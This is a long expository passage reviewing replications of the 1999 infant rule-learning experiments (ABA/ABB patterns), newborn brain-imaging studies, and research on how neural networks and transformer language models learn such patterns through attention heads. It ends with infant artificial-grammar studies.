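Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) published the first exact repetition of the original procedure, in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*. They repeated the second experiment in four Dutch laboratories, using the original syllable recordings and the headturn procedure, and tested 96 seven-month-olds, six times as many as Marcus and colleagues had. The infants looked for an average of 6.60 seconds while hearing rule-breaking strings and 6.52 seconds while hearing rule-following ones (p = 0.70).

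A large *p*-value can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too few to reveal one. To separate these possibilities, Geambașu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

The study's Bayes factor was 3.08, just inside the range for moderate evidence. By a common convention, a value from 1 to 3 is barely worth mentioning, 3 to 10 is moderate evidence and 10 to 30 is strong. Technical faults weakened the study slightly. One laboratory failed to randomize the order of the test strings for its 17 infants, and another lost the last three trials of 10 infants. However, none of the four laboratories found a difference close to the original one.

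Geambașu and colleagues suggested that the sounds may have been the problem. The synthesizer produced English syllables, some with vowels and consonants that Dutch infants rarely hear. Infants attending to unfamiliar sounds might not notice the pattern, and two minutes may be too short for them to get used to the sounds.

### ManyBabies 3

Several of the same researchers helped lead ManyBabies 3, so the two failures come from overlapping teams. The ManyBabies project had a different purpose, which was to measure the effect across ages, languages and laboratory methods, and its members made new stimuli for this. A journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, which committed them to their predictions and main analysis.

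Between January 2023 and March 2024, 30 laboratories tested 839 infants, nearly all of them from 5 to 12 months old. The infants lived in 16 countries and had 33 main languages. Visser and colleagues excluded 158 infants, mostly because of equipment faults, experimenter mistakes, fussiness or too few usable trials. They also set aside 31 from a laboratory that had accidentally played the familiarization strings for twice the planned time. That left 650 infants and 6,975 test trials.

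A man recorded the syllables, which used only consonants and vowels that are common across languages. Infants first heard strings such as *fe ka fe* or *fe ka ka*, then heard *lo ni lo*, *lo ni ni*, *ti so ti* and *ti so so* in the test. The A and B syllables in a string never shared a consonant or a vowel, so both the consonants and the vowels followed the pattern. In several of the original strings, all three syllables had the same vowel.

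#### The main analysis

Some infants look longer than others at everything, and so do the infants in some laboratories. Visser and colleagues handled this with a mixed model, which estimates the effects of interest while allowing each infant and each laboratory its own average. In outline:

log(looking time) = overall average + *b* × pattern + effects of age, method, language background and trial number + infant's own deviation + laboratory's own deviation + remaining variation

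Here "pattern" is ½ for a rule-following string and −½ for a rule-breaking one, so *b* is the difference between the two kinds of string. Because the model uses logarithms, small values of *b* can be read as percentages. A novelty preference would make *b* negative.

The estimate was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.02. The data are therefore compatible with infants looking up to about 3% longer at rule-breaking strings or up to about 2% longer at rule-following ones. For a six-second look, 3% is about a fifth of a second. In the first 1999 experiment, infants looked about 40% longer at rule-breaking strings.

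Infants' looking times fell steadily from over seven seconds on the first trial to about five on the last, so the measurements were not just noise. The infants lost interest as expected, at the same rate for both kinds of string.

#### What a Bayes factor of 30 means

The Bayes factor for no difference between the two kinds of string was 29.72, which means the observed looking times were about 30 times as probable if the pattern made no difference as if it did. The odds that infants cannot learn the pattern also depend on what one believed before, so they are not necessarily 30 to 1. Someone who had thought the effect four times as likely to exist as not would now think it about 7.4 times as likely not to exist.

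The number also depends on which effects are considered plausible if there is one. Visser and colleagues kept their software's default, a flat distribution over every possible value. This makes a tenfold difference in looking time as plausible as a 5% difference, and it puts so much probability on very large effects that it predicts a small one badly. A flat distribution over an infinite range also can't have a total probability of 1, so the exact figure partly reflects a convention in the software. Under the more realistic assumption that any difference would typically be around 10% in either direction, the same estimate favours no difference by roughly 7 to 1, which is moderate rather than strong evidence against an effect. The narrow interval around zero doesn't depend on any of these choices and is the better guide to what the study found.

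#### Laboratories, ages and other checks

Thirty of the 31 samples showed no significant effect (one laboratory contributed two samples). The exception had usable data from 15 infants. With 31 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two false positives. Results also varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, unlike those of the experiments in the meta-analysis.

The effect did not depend on an infant's age, how much of a second language the infant heard, or whether the laboratory used headturns, central fixation or eye tracking. Contrary to another of Visser and colleagues' predictions, infants did not look longer at strings with an immediate repetition, but the Bayes factor was only about 2, too small to rule out such a preference.

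The result held up when they changed how they handled the data:

- They required at least two seconds of looking on each trial instead of one.
- They raised the minimum number of usable trials per infant from 2 to 3, 4, 6, 9 and finally all 12.
- They included only infants who had completed one trial of each kind close together.
- They dropped every trial that came after a missing one.
- They looked at only the first four trials, in case the preference faded quickly.

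The 31 infants who had accidentally heard four minutes of familiarization showed no effect. Neither did the 19 seven-month-olds who were learning English and were tested with headturns, the group most like the original participants. A sample of 19 is too small to detect a small effect, but it would probably have been enough to detect one as large as those reported in 1999.

The ManyBabies 3 result circulated before publication. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*, a 2024 blog post, listed it among the null results, and Visser and colleagues posted a preprint in 2025. There seems to be no published reply yet.

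### Why the results differ

The new syllables can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch infants heard the original ones and showed no effect either. Infants may need sounds that are both familiar and rich in the right way. The original sounds were foreign to the Dutch infants, and the ManyBabies infants heard sounds that were less foreign but new to the experiment. Neither study played the original recordings to infants learning English. Gerken's pilot in the United States probably came closest, and it failed, though a footnote about a pilot is weak evidence. Visser and colleagues point out that a rule over variables should apply to any syllables an infant can tell apart. If infants succeed only with one set, the case for an abstract rule is weaker, even if the 1999 result was correct.

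A related suggestion is that the infants in the original study used rhythm or intonation, which the ManyBabies team had evened out. Geambașu and colleagues measured the original syllables at 217 to 415 milliseconds. In both pairs of test syllables, A was longer than B, which gave *ba po ba* a slight long-short-long rhythm. But A was longer in only 9 of the 16 familiarization pairs, so rhythm did not reliably indicate the pattern. The Dutch infants heard the same cue but did not use it. Other researchers have reported rule learning with syllables matched for length, loudness and pitch, which also counts against this explanation.

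Publication bias probably accounts for much of the gap between the meta-analysis and ManyBabies 3. Seventeen of the 20 reports that Rabagliati and colleagues found were journal articles, and infant experiments are usually small, so those that reach significance tend to overstate the effect. Clara Levelt, a leader of the Dutch study, told Leiden University (2022) that when only positive results are published, "it is hard to get a full picture of reality". In other areas of psychology, meta-analyses have tended to give larger effects than replications by many laboratories. But for infants' preference for infant-directed speech, a recent meta-analysis found an effect close to the multi-laboratory estimate.

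Bias and luck explain the original experiments less well. If the true effect were 0.25, roughly 60 infants in 100 would look longer at rule-breaking strings, and 15 or more infants out of 16 would do so in about one experiment in 300. Marcus and colleagues got such a result three times in a row. Something about their infants, sounds or procedure may have made the task much easier, or small decisions during data collection may have enlarged the difference. Rabagliati and colleagues note that infant researchers often have to make subjective decisions, such as whether a baby was too fussy to include. Marcus and colleagues gave their rule for excluding fussy infants but not the number excluded, so readers can't judge how much this mattered. They also played the first six infants in experiment 1 three minutes of speech instead of two, but the later experiments succeeded without this change.

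Infants may have changed in the more than two decades between the original study and the replications. Visser and colleagues mention possible changes in infants' surroundings, in their attention and in which families volunteer. McMillan and colleagues raise the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible influence on another ManyBabies project that failed to find its expected effect. But such changes cannot explain the earlier failures. Gerken's pilot failed only a few years after the original study, and Geambașu reported further failures in a 2018 dissertation, before the pandemic.

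Most of the evidence fits the explanation that the effect in this task is small or absent and that selective publication has made it look larger. This explanation does not account for the size of the original effects. Visser and colleagues conclude only that infants' success at the task depends on the circumstances and is not robust. That conclusion also removes a premise from the 1999 argument about neural networks, which depended on infants succeeding where the networks failed.

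### No measured preference, or nothing learned

The null result in ManyBabies 3 doesn't prove that the infants learned nothing, since novelty and familiarity preferences may have cancelled out. Cancellation between younger and older infants is unlikely. The Hunter and Ames model predicts that older infants will shift further toward novelty, but the difference between the two kinds of string did not change with age, even though the age range was wide. A mixture of preferences among infants of the same age would be harder to detect. Visser and colleagues had planned to estimate a separate preference for each infant, but had to drop this because the full model would not converge.

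The follow-up *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* describes 86 of the ManyBabies 3 infants, who did an eye-tracking version of the task twice, six months apart. They were 5 to 12 months old the first time and 11 to 18 months old the second. They showed no evidence of rule learning at either age. If lasting individual preferences had cancelled out in the group average, the same infants should have shown the same preference both times, but the evidence for that was very weak. This doesn't rule out individual preferences, because a preference can reverse as an infant develops, and looking times are an unreliable measure of any one child's preference.

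#### Brain responses in newborns

Brain imaging can show that infants distinguish two patterns even if they don't prefer one. Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through an infant's scalp and measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in brain activity. In 2008 Judit Gervain and colleagues used it to test newborns on a mix of ABB strings, such as *mu ba ba*, and ABC strings, such as *mu ba ge*, in which all three syllables differ. The newborns' brains responded more strongly to ABB. A separate group showed no detectable difference between their responses to ABA and ABC. A 2012 study found that newborns also distinguish AAB from ABC, and AAB from ABB.

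*Hemispheric Asymmetries in Repetition Enhancement and Suppression Effects in the Newborn Brain* notes that Gervain and colleagues combined 20 syllables into 140 different strings for each pattern, so the newborns in the 2008 study can't have relied on memory for whole strings. But this doesn't show that they learned a rule during the experiment, because a brain that reacts whenever a syllable immediately repeats would respond more to *mu ba ba* from the first string onward. Schonberg and colleagues accordingly classify both newborn studies as tests of telling patterns apart, not of learning a pattern and extending it to new items. The infants in the 1999 study and in ManyBabies 3 had a harder task because they had to apply a pattern from familiarization to new syllables.

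The size of the brain effect is also easy to overstate. *Reproducibility of infant fNIRS studies* (Gemignani, de la Cruz-Pavía et al., 2023) combined 23 studies of 487 infants up to nine months old. Eleven had never appeared in a journal, so including them reduces the risk of publication bias. In the left temporal region, an area involved in processing speech, the average response to repetition patterns was 0.27 relative to a resting baseline, and it did not vary reliably between laboratories. However, an infant's brain may respond to almost any speech, so some of that response may not be specific to repetition.

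*Brain responses to repetition-based rule-learning do not exhibit sex differences* (Gemignani and Gervain, 2024) makes the more relevant comparison, between strings with and without a repetition, using seven studies of 150 newborns and six-month-olds. The response to repetition was larger by 0.122, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.236, which only just excludes zero. None of the four brain regions showed a reliable difference by itself, including the left frontal region, although *The newborn brain is sensitive to the communicative function of language* describes areas there as specialized for extracting structure from speech. Gemignani and Gervain consider repetition-based rule-learning robust and present from birth, which is a confident reading of such a small difference.

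If the newborn results are right, infants in ManyBabies 3 could probably hear that *ni ni* was a repetition. They may not have learned that the familiarization strings had repetition in common, or they may have learned it but not been interested enough in a change of pattern to look longer. Geambașu and colleagues point out that children eventually learn rules far more complicated than ABB, so the ability to generalize must appear at some age. Schonberg and colleagues found that 14-month-olds could learn where a repetition occurred in four-item sequences but 11-month-olds could not, though each group had only 40 infants.

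Two other ManyBabies projects are testing the same kind of rule using near-infrared spectroscopy and pupil size. If infants' brains or pupils respond to the rule-breaking strings even though their looking times do not differ, that would be good evidence that they learned the pattern and that it did not show up in their looking times.

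## ABA and ABB patterns in neural networks and language models

The dispute over neural networks began when Marcus and colleagues trained one on the infants' familiarization strings and it could not distinguish test strings that followed the rule from those that broke it. The infants' success has since failed to replicate, but the network's failure does not depend on that result, because it follows from how such networks learn. Language models now complete ABA and ABB patterns with few mistakes, and researchers have begun to trace how they do it.

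### Why the 1999 network failed

The network was a simple recurrent network, the design that Elman had used in 1990 to predict letters. It received one syllable at a time and predicted the next. Activity passed from input units through a hidden layer to output units. Context units stored the hidden layer's activity at each step and fed it back at the next, so a prediction could depend on earlier syllables.

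In the simplest version, every syllable has its own input unit and its own output unit. The first infant experiment used eight syllables in familiarization and four others at test, so the network needs 12 units at each end. The training algorithm, backpropagation, adjusts the weight from an input unit to a hidden unit as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the hidden unit × activity of the input unit

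The syllable *wo* never occurs in familiarization, so the activity of its input unit is always zero, and the weights leading out of that unit keep their random starting values however long training lasts. The correct value for the *wo* output unit is also zero at every training step, so training adjusts the weights leading into it until the unit stays off. Given *wo fe* at test, the network should predict *wo*, but the weights from the *wo* input unit carry no information about the pattern, and the network has learned never to predict *wo*.

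Marcus called this property training independence, because what the network learns about *ga* does not change the connections that belong to *wo*. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, measured its effect on a simpler task that Marcus devised in 1998, copying five-digit binary numbers. They trained a network on the 16 even numbers, which all end in 0, and tested it on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs, it copied every even number correctly but only 12% of the odd ones. People usually copy the odd numbers without trouble.

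A network has a better chance with new syllables if each syllable activates several units, one for each phonetic feature, because a new syllable may then share units with old ones. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, show the limits of this with a three-feature example. If the training items are [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1], a network can predict [1, 1, 0], because each feature has already taken the value it has there. It would never predict [0, 1, 0], because the first feature was never 0 in training. For the same reason, the voicing control in the second infant experiment meant that such a network could not predict the test strings.

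Marcus and colleagues criticized the popular kind of network that lacked explicit machinery for variables. They did not rule out that other networks could learn the rule, and they mentioned one, by Hummel and Holyoak, that had such machinery and might form the basis of a successful model.

### Replies from network researchers

James McClelland and David Plaut agreed that a network can generalize to a new item only if the item activates some of the units that training has affected. But they pointed out that this overlap need not exist in the input, because networks learn internal representations, and infants have heard months of speech from which to learn theirs. If an infant's hearing already registers whether each syllable matches the one before, the last two syllables of an AAB string register as "same, different" and those of an ABB string as "different, same". A purely statistical learner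 could learn to tell these patterns apart. Marcus answered that a device able to compare any two syllables is already applying a rule over variables, so this explanation moves the rule elsewhere without eliminating it.

Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, defended a simulation of a network that had learned to detect sameness. They first trained it on 120 syllables to signal whether each syllable matched the one before, then trained it to distinguish ABA strings from ABB strings. On strings of new syllables, its output should have been near 0 for ABA and near 1 for ABB. The outputs were 0.004 for *ba po ba* and 0.008 for *ko ga ko*, and 0.853 for *ba po po* and 0.622 for *ko ga ga*.

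Marcus objected that the simulation still contained a rule, because the feedback during training came from a program that applied "if *x* equals *y*, output 1, otherwise 0". Seidenberg and Elman replied that feedback does not turn a network into a rule. In their view, a rule operates over variables and ignores incidental properties of the items, whereas a network relies on those properties. Alhama and Zuidema accept that a network can learn from rule-based feedback without containing a rule, but add that the simulation was a poor model of the experiment because the infants received no feedback and heard strings of only one pattern.

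Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, let a network keep learning during the test. They gave it an extra layer between the input units and the hidden layer. After training, they froze the weights leading into the hidden layer, which preserved some of what the network had learned about the pattern. Other weights adapted to the new syllables over ten passes through each test string. Sixteen networks, eight trained on each pattern, predicted the rule-following strings significantly better than the rule-breaking ones.

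Marcus doubted that this network had learned a rule, and tested it by swapping the positions of the new syllables. After training on ABA strings and repeated presentations of *wo fe wo*, it made larger errors on *fe wo fe*, which follows the rule, than on *fe wo wo*, which breaks it. It had apparently matched *wo* to an old syllable such as *ga*, and *fe* to one such as *ti*, and so predicted *wo* in third place whichever syllable came first. The model also needs an outside mechanism to freeze the right weights at the right moment. Vilcu and Hadley, in *Two Apparent “Counterexamples” To Marcus*, likewise asked whether this network and one by Shultz and Bale had learned the grammars or only reproduced the infants' results.

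Alhama and Zuidema reviewed ten networks proposed in reply and judged the debate still unsettled after 20 years. Three contained a ready-made repetition detector. Most started with no earlier experience, and they generally needed many passes through material that infants heard for two minutes.

Researchers also disagreed about what counted as success. Christiansen and Curtin reported that a network's internal activity distinguished the two kinds of test string. Marcus pointed out that with only four distinct strings and 80 hidden units, there was almost certain to be some way of separating them. Most of the tests measured only whether a network responded differently to the two patterns. This is easier than predicting the third syllable, but infants' looking times can't show more than a difference in response either.

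*Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) noted that the existing proposals also left open whether commonly used networks could learn identity rules in general.

### Attention heads and induction heads

Training independence disappears if different inputs share the same weights. When Mitchell and Bowers applied one set of weights at every digit position, their network copied all the odd numbers correctly. Sharing weights across syllables also let a network classify ABA and ABB strings made of new syllables. But Mitchell and Bowers tailored the weight sharing to each task. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses the same weights at every position in a text, whatever the task, and has a general method of comparing tokens.

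At each position, a transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there and changes from layer to layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from one position to another. From the vector at each position, a head computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then outputs an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matched:

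output at position *i* = sum over positions *j* of (weight of *j*) × (value at *j*)

The weight of *j* is larger when the query at *i* and the key at *j* point in similar directions. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values contain that information. A head can select a position because its token matches the current one but pass on different information, such as the token's place in the string.

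An ordinary induction head continues sequences that have already occurred in the prompt. If the prompt contains *wo fe* and later another *wo*, the head attends strongly to the token that followed the first *wo*, which makes the model more likely to predict *fe*. (Heads that match several preceding tokens are called n-gram heads.) An induction head is little help with ABA when every example uses different tokens, because the model has to predict the second A immediately after B, and B has not occurred earlier in the prompt, so there is no previous continuation to copy.

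### Three stages on one prompt

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, solves this problem. They gave it two complete examples and the start of a third, using randomly chosen English tokens. An ABA prompt might look like this:

lamp ^ river ^ lamp  
spoon ^ cloud ^ spoon  
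chair ^ frost ^

The correct continuation is *chair*. For ABB it would be *frost*. Over 2,000 prompts, the model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that it reaches the answer in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the last word of each complete example. At the second *lamp*, the query matches the key of the first *lamp*. The value passed on represents the position of that first *lamp* in its example, with little information about the word itself. The output amounts to "same as the first item", or the variable A. The second *spoon* gets the same label.
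2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt, where the next word is due. They give high weights to the last item of each complete example, now labeled A, and their output is a prediction that A comes next here too.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads turn A back into a word. They give a high weight to the first item of the unfinished example and copy its identity, which makes *chair* the likely next token.

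With ABB examples, the first stage would link each third item to the second, so the label would be B and the retrieval heads would copy *frost*. The last stage is dereferencing, a programming term for using a variable to look up the value stored under it.

### Copying activity between prompts

The weights that a head gives to different positions fit this account, but they don't show that the head affects the answer. To test that, Yang and colleagues copied activity from one prompt into the model's processing of another. For the first two stages, they paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt that used the same words:

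| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | lamp river lamp | spoon cloud spoon | chair frost | chair |
| ABB prompt | river lamp lamp | cloud spoon spoon | frost chair | chair |

Each complete example ends in the same word in both prompts, but that word is A in the ABA prompt and B in the ABB prompt. The experimenters run the ABB prompt, record a head's output at those words, and substitute it for the same head's output while the model processes the ABA prompt. If the head represents only the word, the substitution should make no difference. If it represents the variable, the model should treat the ABA examples as ABB and answer *frost*. The correct answer to both original prompts is *chair*, so transferring the answer from the ABB prompt could not produce *frost*.

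They scored the effect using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

score = [logit(*frost*) − logit(*chair*)] after copying − [logit(*frost*) − logit(*chair*)] before copying

For example, if the difference between the logits went from −4 to 2, the score would be 6. A few heads in the early layers had high scores at the last word of each example, and a few in the middle layers had high scores at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two prompts with the same rule and swapped only *chair* and *frost*. The heads that carried the word itself across were in later layers.

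They also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same result. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the model's ordinary induction heads (the correlation between the two scores was 0.13).

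This is good evidence that the three sets of heads account for much of the model's performance, although the copying and switching-off tests each used only 20 prompts. The variables are not completely abstract, because the output of the first two sets of heads also contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three stages.

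### How much the examples contribute

Llama3-70B was already accurate after two examples, so its results don't show what happens inside a model that still gets the pattern wrong. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for the same three stages in smaller models, mainly Google's Gemma 2-2B. On ABA prompts, that model was right 1% of the time with no examples, 17% with one, 93% with four and 99% with ten. With no examples, the prompt is just two words, so it doesn't indicate which rule to follow.

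The three stages were detectable after a single example. From one example to ten, mostly the same heads remained important, but their effect on the answer grew, up to eightfold for one of them. To test whether the heads could already perform their function, Wessel copied their output from a ten-example prompt into prompts with one example or none.

| Examples in the prompt | ABA, unaided | ABA, after copying | ABB, unaided | ABB, after copying |
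|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 56% | 8% | 73% |
| 1 | 17% | 88% | 57% | 93% |

Wessel also gave the model a two-word prompt with no examples and copied in the output of only 16 of its 208 heads, seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, from an ABA or ABB prompt. (Symbol abstraction heads work at the end of a complete example, so this prompt had no place to copy their output.) The model repeated the first word when the output came from an ABA prompt and the second when it came from an ABB prompt. The prompts ended in the same words, so the retrieval heads could have simply carried the answer across, but copying those heads alone raised ABA accuracy to only 18%.

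A further test used ten-example prompts that shared no words with the target prompt. For Llama 3.1-8B with one example, copying the symbolic induction heads raised ABA accuracy from 60% to 83%, the same gain as with shared words. The gain was about two-thirds as large as with shared words in Gemma, and about half as large in a third model, Qwen 3-4B. The heads in those two models seem to carry a mixture of the rule and the words used to show it.

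Wessel also replaced the examples with a function vector, an average of the heads' output over many prompts that follow one rule. Adding an amplified ABA vector to Gemma's activity on a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads switched off, accuracy reached only 13%. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a signal in a circuit that already exists in the weights. On this account, the model gains the ability to apply the rule to new combinations of words during pretraining, and the prompt supplies evidence about which rule to apply.

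All three models were more accurate on ABB than on ABA after one example. Some researchers have suggested that infants also find immediate repetitions easier, but the models' advantage could come from a general tendency to repeat the most recent word.

### Training networks from scratch

Llama's training text is too large and varied for researchers to tell which part of it produced the three stages. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, instead trained small transformers from random weights on ABA and ABB prompts alone. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of another, and the network had to predict the missing token.

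They measured the mechanism with a "flip rate". They first averaged the network's activity at the last token of complete ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. Then, while the network processed a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from its activity at that position and added the ABB average. For ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high rate suggests that the network represents the rule independently of the particular tokens and that this representation affects its answer.

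Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 upward |
| Share of tokens that only ever appear as A or only as B | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 upward |
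| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

Networks trained on low-diversity data still answered nearly all ordinary test prompts correctly when every token had a fixed role, because they could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs. Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by reversing the roles at test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 then failed, while those with a larger vocabulary succeeded, even though they could have learned the same shortcut from their training data.

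Some networks used the shortcut only temporarily. Those with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens first reached high accuracy without the mechanism and developed it much later in training. A much smaller network, with 0.5 million weights instead of 86 million, already had the mechanism when it first became accurate on the 50-token vocabulary, with a flip rate of 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

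They then removed features of the transformer that might favour variables. Using the same vector for queries, keys and values made no difference, and neither did giving each position its own weights in part of the network. Replacing the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network still gave a flip rate of about 90%. Finally, they trained a multilayer perceptron, a much older design that passes information through successive layers without attention. It reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to become accurate.

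This suggests that varied data matters more than attention, but it doesn't explain everything Yang and colleagues found. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. Instead, they placed the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the final position's vector, then rotated the correct one, depending on the rule, into the part that determines the output. It is unknown how the multilayer perceptron applies the rule.

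### Familiar tokens and unseen ones

Yang and colleagues call their tokens arbitrary because they chose them at random, so that the usual associations between words could not reveal the answer. But *chair* and *frost* are ordinary English tokens, and pretraining had already adjusted Llama3-70B's weights for such tokens, whereas the 1999 network had never received *wo* in training. A network does not have to overcome training independence to complete a pattern with a familiar word in an unfamiliar combination.

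The same applies to most of the results from Li and Webb. In the vocabulary experiment, networks with a 10,000-token vocabulary were trained on two million prompts, each containing four different tokens, so an average token occurred in about 800 prompts. The test prompts were new combinations of tokens from the same vocabulary. The condition with only 200 training prompts came closer to the 1999 problem, because those prompts could contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens. In that condition, the networks memorized the training prompts and did not generalize.

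Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, analyzed tasks whose test symbols do not appear in training. They proved that standard multilayer perceptrons fail on such tasks however much training data they have. This is compatible with the perceptron's success in Li and Webb's experiment, where training had included the test tokens.

Transformers can do better, at least when they only have to classify. Suppose training strings such as *AA* and *BB* have the label 1, and strings such as *AB* have the label −1. The network must then label *CC* and *CD* without having met *C* or *D*. An unseen symbol has a random, untrained vector, but two copies of it still have the same vector, and a transformer can compare the vectors at two positions directly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error on unseen symbols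 is no larger than

*C*√(log(1/*δ*)/*n*) + *C*√(1/*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of training strings, *C* is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and *δ* is a small allowed probability of failure. The diversity *ρ* is 1 divided by the share of a pattern's strings that contain the pattern's most common symbol. The proof concerns a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer is trained. Both terms must shrink for the guarantee to be useful, so adding strings made from the same few symbols is not enough. In the infants' 16 familiarization strings, each syllable occurred in four, so *ρ* was only 4.

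Producing an unseen symbol is harder than classifying one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large vectors fail even to copy a symbol absent from training, although adding one adjustable number to each attention head fixes this. The 1999 network had the same difficulty producing *wo* because it had learned never to predict it. To complete *wo fe* with *wo*, a network must both classify and produce unseen symbols, whereas an infant in the looking-time task only has to tell two patterns apart.

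Familiar tokens may still be the fairer test for comparison with infants, because infants had heard sounds like *wo* and *fe* before the experiment. McClelland and Plaut's suggestion that earlier learning could supply the missing overlap is therefore more plausible now than in 1999, when nobody had shown a network learning such a general mechanism from ordinary text. It is still unknown whether an infant's experience is varied enough to have the same effect.

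This gap is serious because of the amount of training involved. Li and Webb's transformer became accurate after about 480,000 prompts (20,000 training steps of 24 prompts each) and received the correct answer every time, whereas the infants heard 48 strings and were never corrected. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) cites experiments in which bees learned identity relations from a small set of trials, so extensive training on the task itself can't be necessary for every learner. A network that had already developed the mechanism, as Gemma had, might need little exposure at test, but two minutes of strings would not create that mechanism in any of the networks described here.

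Marcus's 1999 argument still holds for the simple recurrent network. It does not show that the ability to handle variables must be innate, because Llama3-70B developed something close to it during training. But Yang and colleagues see their result as support for the older claim that abstract reasoning requires some kind of symbols, and Marcus had always accepted that the right sort of network could represent variables. Whether Llama's ability counts as handling variables depends on how strict the definition is. Seidenberg and Elman's 1999 standard requires a rule to ignore incidental properties of the items, and Llama does not fully meet it because its attention heads keep some information about which words they are processing.

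## Strings generated by a finite-state grammar

Every ABA or ABB string has three items, whereas sentences vary in length and the same word can occur at different points in them. To study learning from strings that vary like this, experimenters often use a finite-state grammar, which is a set of states joined by arrows, with a word on each arrow. To make a string, they begin at the start state, follow arrows and write down the word on each, and stop at a state where the grammar permits an ending. The words that can come next depend only on the current state.

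Gomez and Gerken (1999), in *Artificial grammar learning by 1-year-olds leads to specific and abstract knowledge*, played infants strings from a grammar equivalent to this one:

| State | Possible next words | Can the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *vot* (go to 1), *pel* (go to 2) | No |
| 1 | *pel* (stay in 1), *jic* (go to 3) | No |
| 2 | *tam* (go to 4) | No |
| 3 | *rud* (go to 2) | Yes |
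| 4 | *pel* (go to 1), *jic* (go to 3), *rud* (go to 5) | Yes |
| 5 | *rud* (stay in 5) | Yes |

The string *vot jic rud tam* is legal because it passes through states 1, 3 and 2 and ends in state 4. *Pel tam rud* and *vot pel pel jic* are legal too. *Vot tam pel rud jic* is illegal, since *vot* leads to state 1 and no arrow for *tam* leaves that state. The grammar generates 23 strings of three to six words in which no word occurs more than three times in a row.

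### Adults and one-year-olds

Arthur Reber used such a grammar with adults in 1967. In the standard version of the experiment, people memorize letter strings without knowing that they follow rules. The experimenter then reveals that there are rules, though not what they are, and asks people to sort new strings into legal and illegal. They typically get about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%, and can seldom state the rules. Reber concluded that people had learned the grammar's structure unconsciously. In 1969 he reported that the learning carried over to strings made of different letters.

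Gomez and Gerken adapted the method for infants, who were about 12 months old in the first two experiments and about 11 and a half months old in the other two. The infants heard ten strings from one grammar about twice each, in a little over a minute. After a five-minute break, they heard new legal strings and illegal ones in the headturn procedure.

| Experiment | Illegal strings | Looking at legal strings | Looking at illegal strings | Infants who looked longer at legal strings |
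|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and last words swapped | 6.71 s | 4.61 s | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | Legal first and last words, wrong order between them | 8.00 s | 5.99 s | 12 of 16 |
| 3 | Strings from another grammar | 8.82 s | 6.45 s | 13 of 16 |
| 4 | Strings from another grammar, all test words new | 6.67 s | 5.18 s | 12 of 16 |

All four differences were statistically significant, with *p*-values from 0.003 to 0.042. They are familiarity preferences, which Gomez and Gerken had expected because infants in earlier studies had listened longer to natural speech than to altered speech.

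The speaker might have read the illegal strings with a different intonation. To check, Gomez and Gerken filtered the recordings from experiment 2 so that only the rhythm and intonation remained, and asked eight adults to judge them. The adults were right 52% of the time, compared with 83% for unfiltered recordings. In experiment 3, half the infants heard one grammar before the test and half heard the other, which is the usual control for a preference for certain strings.

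The strongest claim comes from Experiment 4. Infants who had heard *fim sog fim fim tup* might hear *pel tam pel pel jic* in the test, with *pel* replacing *fim*, *tam* replacing *sog* and *jic* replacing *tup*. They had heard none of the test words during exposure, so remembering particular words could not help them. Gomez and Gerken concluded that the infants had learned something more abstract than which word follows which.

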